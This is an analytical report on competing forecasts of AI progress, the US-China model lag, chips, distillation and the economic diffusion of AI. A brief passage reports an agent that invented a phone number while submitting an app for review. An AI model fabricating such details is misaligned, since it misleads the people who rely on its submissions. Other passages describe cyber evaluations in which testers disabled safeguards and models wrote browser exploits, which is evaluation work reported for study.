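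They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything else that people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology until then. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Their main expectations have dates:

| Date | Expectation | Who holds it |
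|---|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | AI may match or beat human experts on all the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited for their leading 2025 models | Both camps |
| Early 2029 | Strong AGI has probably not arrived, most people still have jobs, and AI cannot discover new science independently | Both camps |
| End of 2029 | AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | Both camps |
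| 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Median dates for strong AGI | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland respectively |
| About 2035 | Developers have probably fixed such simple failures | The *AI 2027* camp; Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
| About 2075 | People still outperform the best AI in many jobs | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Little that happens before 2029 can therefore favor one camp over the other. If AI discovers new science on its own before then, both camps will have been too cautious. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that gradual early effects would not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

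Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think the exaggeration is smaller, and they treat some tests of AI research as important evidence of how close automation is.

Both camps want independent audits of frontier developers, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good and that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

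In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade, meaning by late 2035. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland give no such condition for their own view. A missed median date would not refute them either, because a median of 2030 leaves an even chance that strong AGI comes later. All three have already moved their medians later since *AI 2027* appeared, when Kokotajlo's was 2028 and the other two had 2031.

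Other predictions of fast progress are just as hard to refute. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (May 2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he believes AI able to develop its own successor "could happen within the next two years". Because he wrote "could", his prediction would not be proved wrong if this had not happened by May 2028.

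The joint statement is also mainly about technology, so tests of national power have to come from elsewhere. Someone could expect strong AGI by 2030 and still think that a rival would have it a few months later, or that most of the gains would go to whichever country used it best.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a 2025 conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI and worries that its effects could arrive with little warning. Narayanan told her that it would count against his view if AI trained on games and simulations became good at open-ended tasks in the real world, because AI would then have less need to learn slowly on the job in each organisation.

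Cotra asked about an agent that could plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said such an agent would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect high costs to last. He would also substantially change his views if AI companies began deferring to AI across their business, for example by letting it lead teams, decide what to buy and move large sums of money.

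Reliability takes many trials to establish. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which required filling in forms and passing a review as well as writing code. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where the correct login details were, invented a phone number for the review, and needed a person's help once. The attempt cost about $1,000, mostly because the agent kept checking on the app's progress. One success shows only that an agent can do the task. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than one time in twenty, an evaluator would need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

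In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also say they do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They object to testing such persuasion by whether people give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. If either prediction is wrong, an intelligence agency might gain a great deal from a better model without much reorganisation.

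Narayanan is wary of relying on any one forecast, because a question with a clear yes-or-no answer is usually too narrow. He would rather collect many indicators for each view and let people judge which view fits the evidence better.

### Five paired tests

No writer on either side has put the tests below together. Most of the results in the middle columns are inferences from the two sides' arguments, and the last column shows what comes directly from a named author.

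| Question | Indicator | Result against the lead-centric view | Result against the diffusion-centric view | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long does a lead last? | Length of the longest task the leader's best model can finish, divided by the same figure for its rival | The ratio stays flat or falls after AI has taken over most AI research | The ratio keeps growing for years, although rivals copy what they can | Inferred from Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Ding |
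| Does automated research speed up progress? | How fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls | AI does nearly all the research, but the fall does not speed up | The fall keeps speeding up, and the new systems also do unfamiliar work outside AI companies | Indicator from Toner and colleagues; the condition about outside work from Cotra and Narayanan |
| How long do high-stakes sectors take to adopt? | Years from a successful trial to use in most hospitals without a person checking each case | Adoption takes decades, even for AI far better than doctors | Adoption takes two or three years | Slow adoption is Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction; the number of years is illustrative |
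| Does denying chips widen the gap? | Change in the task-length ratio as one country's share of compute falls | The country has far less compute for years, but the ratio does not grow | The ratio grows with the shortage, and the country cannot make up for it by using AI better | Inferred from Amodei and Ding |
| Do national gains follow model rank or depth of use? | Productivity growth, compared with the rank of a country's models and the share of work hours that AI assists | Countries that use AI heavily gain as much as the leader, without frontier models of their own | The leader gains far more than countries that use AI just as heavily | Inferred from Ding |

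The lead test uses a ratio because the capability gap can widen while the lead in months stays the same, as it does under hyperbolic growth. Such comparisons have to include models that companies keep for internal use. Toner and colleagues expect companies to hold back their best models for longer if those models give them a research advantage. Open-weight models might then fall further behind without outsiders noticing.

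Evidence on automated research may come late. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, up to deciding what to research. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they warned that good data on these might appear only shortly before full automation. Until then, it would help to know whether human researchers keep moving to new kinds of work, since that would suggest that people will stay necessary. Most of this information comes from companies that choose what to release and sometimes want to attract investors.

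Narayanan told a conference in July 2026 that the AI as Normal Technology framework was correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". AI that can learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples, without long trial and error, would count against his and Kapoor's view. Faster research alone would not refute it, because they think most obstacles lie outside the technology. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI needs fewer examples as it takes over more of the research.

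Quick adoption in hospitals would be a serious problem for the diffusion-centric view, but slow adoption would do less harm to the lead-centric view, whose supporters base their case mainly on research, hacking and weapons. Slow adoption would count most against people who expect a frontier lead to bring quick economic dominance. Both camps think AI may still be too unreliable for such settings in 2029, so the hospital test will provide little evidence before the 2030s.

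The chip test requires an estimate of the chips a country has, including smuggled and domestically made ones. A wider gap would support the lead-centric claim about technology, but the claim's supporters would still have to show that the gap brings power. Toner and colleagues think controls could slow a rival's efforts to automate AI research on a large scale, so the controls might have a much greater effect after automation than before it.

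The last test is closest to the question of national power, but only the United States and China can compete for the lead in models, and they differ in many other ways. Countries without frontier models offer a better comparison. If those that use AI more deeply gain more, depth of use matters, though leading could also bring an advantage. Settling this with growth figures will take decades. An earlier sign would be the contrast Ding found in Japan, where productivity rose in the industries that make the technology but lagged in those that use it.

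Military power needs a separate test. CSET's *CyberAI* page summarises a September 2026 report in which Andrew Lohn argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee military or economic benefits without a plan for turning AI into an advantage. For hacking, at least, an experiment could measure how much a lead helps. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year contest that the American defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016, automated systems attacked and defended networks, with defenders responding in seconds. Narayanan wants such contests to run continuously, and says he would consider limits on AI development if the balance shifted towards attackers as AI improved. Organisers could give the attackers a model six months newer than the defenders' and measure how much more damage they did than when both sides had equal models.

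## How large is the American lead, and does it grow by itself?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese developers have been two to fourteen months behind, depending on who measures the lag, when, and with what tests. In most evaluations from 2026, the lag is between four and eight months.

### Counting the months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To measure China's lag on a given day, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model and works out how long ago the best American model was at that level. It treats scores within a point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

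For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Between January and late May, open-weight models were four months behind on average. But the test for catching up was lenient. Epoch's researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model passed if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

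The average difference in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months.

The lead is hard to measure partly because companies release models in jumps. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, just above OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that counting from the nearest model above makes the lag too short, while counting from the nearest one below makes it too long, and prefers to fit smooth lines to the data. A straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would put Kimi K2.6 about seven months behind.

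The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which put it eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to match American models that were only two months old.

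CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to help secure American leadership in AI, so it is not neutral. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them used non-public questions. Its finding is also consistent with Epoch's index, on which another Chinese model from that April, GLM-5.1, scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.

Epoch's researchers think open-weight developers may train for public benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones do, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. They also say American companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. For both reasons, the true lag is probably longer than four months.

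The lowest estimates come from matching overall scores on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, compares each new open model with the earliest closed model that has the same score. This method puts DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, compared with eight in CAISI's estimate. CAISI's figure deserves more weight as a measure of the lag behind the frontier, because DeepSeek's score was matched to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time.

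### The lag in hacking

A frontier lead could matter soonest in hacking, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured separately with 70 tests of narrow skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its conclusion that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed most like a model released 4.3 months before it. The lag was somewhat longer in simulated attacks that take many steps.

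Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that same July. It beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, which is programming what users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how this unsettled American officials and companies, who had been reassured by estimates that the American lead was six to twelve months.

A week later, a joint test by the British and American institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), had a different result. Models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

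The institutes also asked the models to write code that exploits known flaws in the Chrome browser. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models produced such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 produced none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attempts.

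Kimi K3 did not keep its high ranking either, falling from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Barry's later estimate of the hacking lag, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. On that index, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

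### Why scores can converge while the lag does not

Many headlines give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field, put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. The figure came within weeks of CAISI's finding of an eight-month lag, although 2.7 per cent sounds like parity.

CAISI's statistical method helps to explain how both can be true. Statisticians developed it for school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

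p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Under this formula, every 200-point increase on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of answering a given question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times DeepSeek V4's.

On a question that DeepSeek V4 answers correctly half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If both models improve by the same amount until DeepSeek V4 succeeds 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 will succeed 99.6 per cent of the time, and the difference will be less than five points. The difference in ability will not have changed and, if progress is steady, neither will the lag in months.

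The size of the gap therefore depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96 per cent on problems from a mathematics competition for high-school students, but on a set of hard hacking challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 32. A gap that has closed on an old test can also reappear on a new one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, warns against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

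Two estimates of the gap from autumn 2026 differ widely. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That estimate followed the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for an Anthropic model. In late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese model's score was 28 per cent lower.

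The November gap of 18 points cannot be compared directly with the gap in April, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests. In April the best open-weight models, both Chinese, were 6 points behind GPT-5.5, according to the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Chinese models do worse on some of the new tests, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up. Some of the widening may be real, since American companies released several strong models that autumn, but the two figures are not enough to tell how much.

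| Measured by | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | April 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
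| UK AISI, quoted by Clark | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by Mint | October 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, benchmark scores | 3 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis, reported by Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

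### Chips and staff

The main American advantage is compute, though estimates of national totals are rough. Parrack's preliminary estimate is that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, or about 90 per cent of their combined total.

A follower does not need equal compute to reach a level that others have already reached. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and that GPT-5 took about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. xAI's Grok 4 may have taken 86 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, and it scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Epoch calls its estimates for the two American models speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Moonshot AI reached a similar level with much less compute.

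Published methods are one reason. A developer who knows that an approach works can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it. Open weights also help, because Chinese companies can study and build on each other's models. But developers elsewhere, including American ones, can do the same. Since Chinese models lag by four to eight months, anyone in the world can download something close to the American frontier after roughly that long.

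Chips still matter for everything besides the final training run, including experiments and serving customers, and they may matter more as training changes. A model first learns from huge amounts of text, which is called pre-training. Developers then improve it in post-training, often by rewarding it for completing tasks. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67 per cent to 7. Developers in both countries pre-train on much the same internet, but post-training needs specialised data, much of which Chinese developers still have to buy.

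Chinese companies also employ far fewer people. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Qian reports that salaries at Chinese companies are roughly an eighth of those at American ones. She adds that a shortage of compute makes the jobs less attractive, because researchers have less freedom to try new ideas. A lack of chips can therefore slow a developer's work and also make it harder to hire and keep talented researchers.

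China's own chips will not close the gap quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do two quadrillion. It would take 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin in raw arithmetic, but only two to match its memory capacity and about five to match the speed at which it reads memory, so the size of the disadvantage depends on the job.

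Chinese developers have also rented foreign chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on such rentals in autumn 2026. Z.ai then reportedly postponed new models because it had lost access to advanced chips. This is some of the most direct evidence that limits on compute slow Chinese work. However, it concerns only one company, and a late release does not necessarily mean that the American lead has grown.

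### How much does distillation explain?

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using aggressive and targeted distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models, The Korea Times reported. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

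The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer who trained on their answers would collect plenty of ordinary code but few working attacks. The resulting model would be close to the frontier in web design but far behind it in hacking. But Moonshot AI may simply have put little effort into hacking, so the pattern is only weak evidence of copying and of how much it helped.

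A better test began in October, when Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. American companies also increasingly hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which is especially useful for training a rival model. If distillation has been keeping Chinese models close, their lag should grow over the following year. If the lag does not grow, original research and published methods must account for more of the Chinese progress.

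Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could grow to nine months. It starts from an estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and assumes that the new restrictions will work. The article also cites a gap of six to seven months from Epoch as a general measure of intelligence, but that figure appears to be Barry's estimate, which covers only hacking. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell why, because the limits on renting chips and the defences against distillation arrived at almost the same time.

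### Signs of compounding

If AI research by AI were already widening the American lead, the frontier should be rising faster and faster. So far, Epoch AI finds a steady rise since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The faster pace came from a new method, which Chinese developers also adopted within months, as DeepSeek did with R1.

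A straight line on such an index still represents rapid growth. If points on Epoch's scale work like points on CAISI's, each step multiplies the odds of solving a hard problem by the same factor. This resembles steady doubling, where a lead of a given number of months keeps the same value however long the contest lasts.

The lag also has not changed consistently in one direction. Epoch's figure for open-weight models averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, then rose to four months in early 2026. UK AISI's figure for hacking fell over roughly the same period. If American research were speeding itself up enough to outweigh what Chinese developers learn from it, both figures should have risen.

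Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a good reason for caution. It also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration of its research.

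The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74 per cent, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For the pace to double, Claude would have to do half of the work. Its share would reach half around February 2027 if it kept growing by about four percentage points a month, the average rate over the six months to August. Claude may also help with work that people lead, so the pace could double sooner. But doubling could take much longer if the remaining work is harder to automate, or if checking Claude's results takes up much of the time saved.

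Other analysts also found little sign of compounding that month. Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops in AI research "not currently strong enough" for progress to take off on its own. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's data and concluded that its models' performance on real research tasks was flat. If he is right, gains on benchmarks have not yet led to gains in the research that would have to speed up for progress to compound. Both are outsiders' interpretations, and Naam's depends on the data OpenAI chose to publish.

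Some extrapolations in a paper by 22 researchers, also from September 2026, suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, though the paper calls them tentative. This supports the possibility of compounding in the future and is consistent with finding hardly any in 2026.

Even if research does accelerate, the lead will grow only if American developers benefit more than Chinese ones, who can use AI for research too. Suppose China starts seven months behind, and AI then makes American research 1.35 times as fast as before and Chinese research 1.2 times as fast. After a year, the gap in capability has grown by about a quarter, from 7 to 8.8 months of progress at the old pace. But American developers now cover that distance in 6.5 months, so the measured lag has fallen by half a month.

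## How fast is AI use turning into output?

A frontier lead strengthens a country's economy only if people use the models, change how they work and produce more as a result. Access is the easiest step, since anyone with a web browser can open a chatbot. Use grew quickly in the United States in 2026, and programmers wrote far more code with AI than without it. AI had much smaller effects on finished products, company earnings and national productivity.

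### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It rose 2.5 percentage points in the first twenty weeks and 4.8 in the next twenty-six. At the average pace of about 0.7 points a month, half of American firms would be using AI by autumn 2029.

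The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", so the older, much lower figures are not comparable with later ones, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", because of Trump's order. In the first results with the new wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent and the share answering yes fell slightly to 24.2 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the uncertainty. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27 to 28 per cent, so the small drop in yes answers is probably not a real decline in use.

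*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. That headline figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighted by employment, it was 32 per cent. Surveys of workers give higher numbers still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent used generative AI for work in November 2025. A Gallup poll, reported in *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, found that 52 per cent of American employees used any AI at work in May 2026, up from 21 per cent in 2023.

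Much of this use is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4 per cent of a forty-hour week.

### From using AI to working differently

Most small firms that use AI have not rebuilt their work around it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had attended its training programme for small businesses, and 86 per cent of their firms used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who attend a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners, so the figures for small firms overall are likely to be lower.

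*The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue said their firms were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But only 37 per cent of all respondents reported that AI had any effect on their firm's earnings. The figure was 39 per cent in the previous edition, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), and a difference that small could be chance.

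"Scaling" may also mean scaling in one department. Across all 1,719 respondents, 12 per cent were scaling agents in information technology and 3 per cent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Earnings are an imperfect measure of output, since a firm that produces more cheaply may have to pass the savings on to its customers. Even so, a surge in output at large firms should have raised the share that see some effect on earnings.

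### A company that doubled its code

Software is the best place to look for such a surge, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it joins the main program.

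The company reached the target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with colleagues' output in the same months, and estimated that AI had raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with practice. In their data, output rises by about 12 per cent when a developer starts using AI and doubles only after about nine months.

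The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people were not splitting changes into smaller ones to game the public target. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers' checks could not measure whether the extra code was worth having.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. This suggests that sudden breakdowns did not become more common, but it gives little evidence of whether there was slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

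He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Even there, starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Banks, airlines and government agencies rely heavily on old code.

### From writing code to shipping it

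More pull requests do not necessarily mean more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that secret use of AI in the comparison group would matter less. They then measured how much activity changed at each stage of production. The combined effects of the three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) were:

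| Stage | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

The 180 per cent increase in commits thus shrinks to 30 per cent for releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work further along, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of little use without more of the other. With equal weights for the two, which are only illustrative, the formula would be

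Y = (½C^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished software, C is code and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. If C doubles while H stays the same, Y rises by 21 per cent. If C grows without limit, Y still never rises by more than 26 per cent.

Part of the drop may come from how output is measured. AI tends to write long code, so the seventeenfold increase in lines of code overstates the gain. The release figure could understate it, because a company that launches a new version every month may put more features into each one without launching more often.

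Demirer and colleagues also checked whether anyone used the additional software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen less on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen on any of the four sites, and more of these apps fail to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. AI may also be most valuable for software that firms write for their own use, which never appears in an app store.

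Both studies address whether the gains come from better models or longer practice. He and colleagues could not tell, because the company's use of AI rose steeply just as new models came out. When they tested an invented model launch in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues found that gains followed the timing of major launches and grew with each generation of tools. Better models therefore seem to raise coding output. But a firm in Germany or Japan could buy the same tools, so the gain did not depend on being in the country that built them.

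### Signs of faster spread

AI companies' revenue is a cost to their customers, and it can grow much faster than what those customers produce. People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite this revenue, which is harder to dismiss than survey answers because firms rarely keep paying for tools that nobody uses. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only 1.7, so the cost per pull request went from under $2 to about $19.

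That is still small compared with a programmer's salary, and the company may well think it worth the money. Some of the growth also came from developers who switched from Cursor, a rival tool the company dropped in February 2026. One supplier's revenue can therefore rise faster than total AI use.

AI companies themselves should be among the quickest adopters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The researchers found no trace of AI-written pull requests in early 2024, but by the end of the study they could detect AI in 17 per cent of pull requests. The true share must be higher, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. The share may also be different in private code. Use has grown faster than results even at Anthropic, where Claude leads a growing share of the AI research but the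 pace of that research has not doubled.

### Time saved and output gained

Eight in ten respondents told McKinsey that AI had improved their own productivity, more than twice the share that saw an effect on earnings. These findings can both be true because saving time does not always raise official productivity. Suppose AI lets someone do forty hours of work in thirty-eight. If they go home early and the employer records thirty-eight hours, output per hour rises by 5 per cent. If they spend the two hours on unnecessary email, output and recorded hours stay the same, and so does official productivity.

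Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. AI cannot explain all of this improvement, because the period of faster growth begins three years before ChatGPT came out.

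Executives attribute little productivity growth to AI. In the March 2026 version of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. According to 24 Chasa, a revised version in October covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, who estimated that AI had added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Over three years that comes to about 0.6 per cent, which is within the range of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent that the 2024 survey of American adults implied.

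If the same estimate held for the United States alone, AI would account for about a tenth of current productivity growth. National statistics cannot confirm or rule out an effect that small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its growth figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, a change more than three times as large as AI's estimated contribution.

In the March version, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 per cent a year. Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21 per cent did, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed, a technology news site. Firms find it harder to predict the results of using AI. The same paper found that early adopters'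 reasons for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

### Is this faster than earlier technologies?

People can quickly buy AI, try it and write code with it, but reviewing the code, turning it into a product, finding users for it and changing how an ordinary firm works are all slow. He and colleagues see the same pattern in the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought benefits only after a delay and alongside new skills and reorganised work. The same happened with electric motors in factories.

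The delay may be shorter this time. The software company rebuilt its review process within a year, while factory owners took decades to rearrange their machines. AI helped by taking over much of the reviewing when people fell behind. This is some evidence that AI can remove obstacles to its own use, though it comes from one company in the industry where that is easiest.

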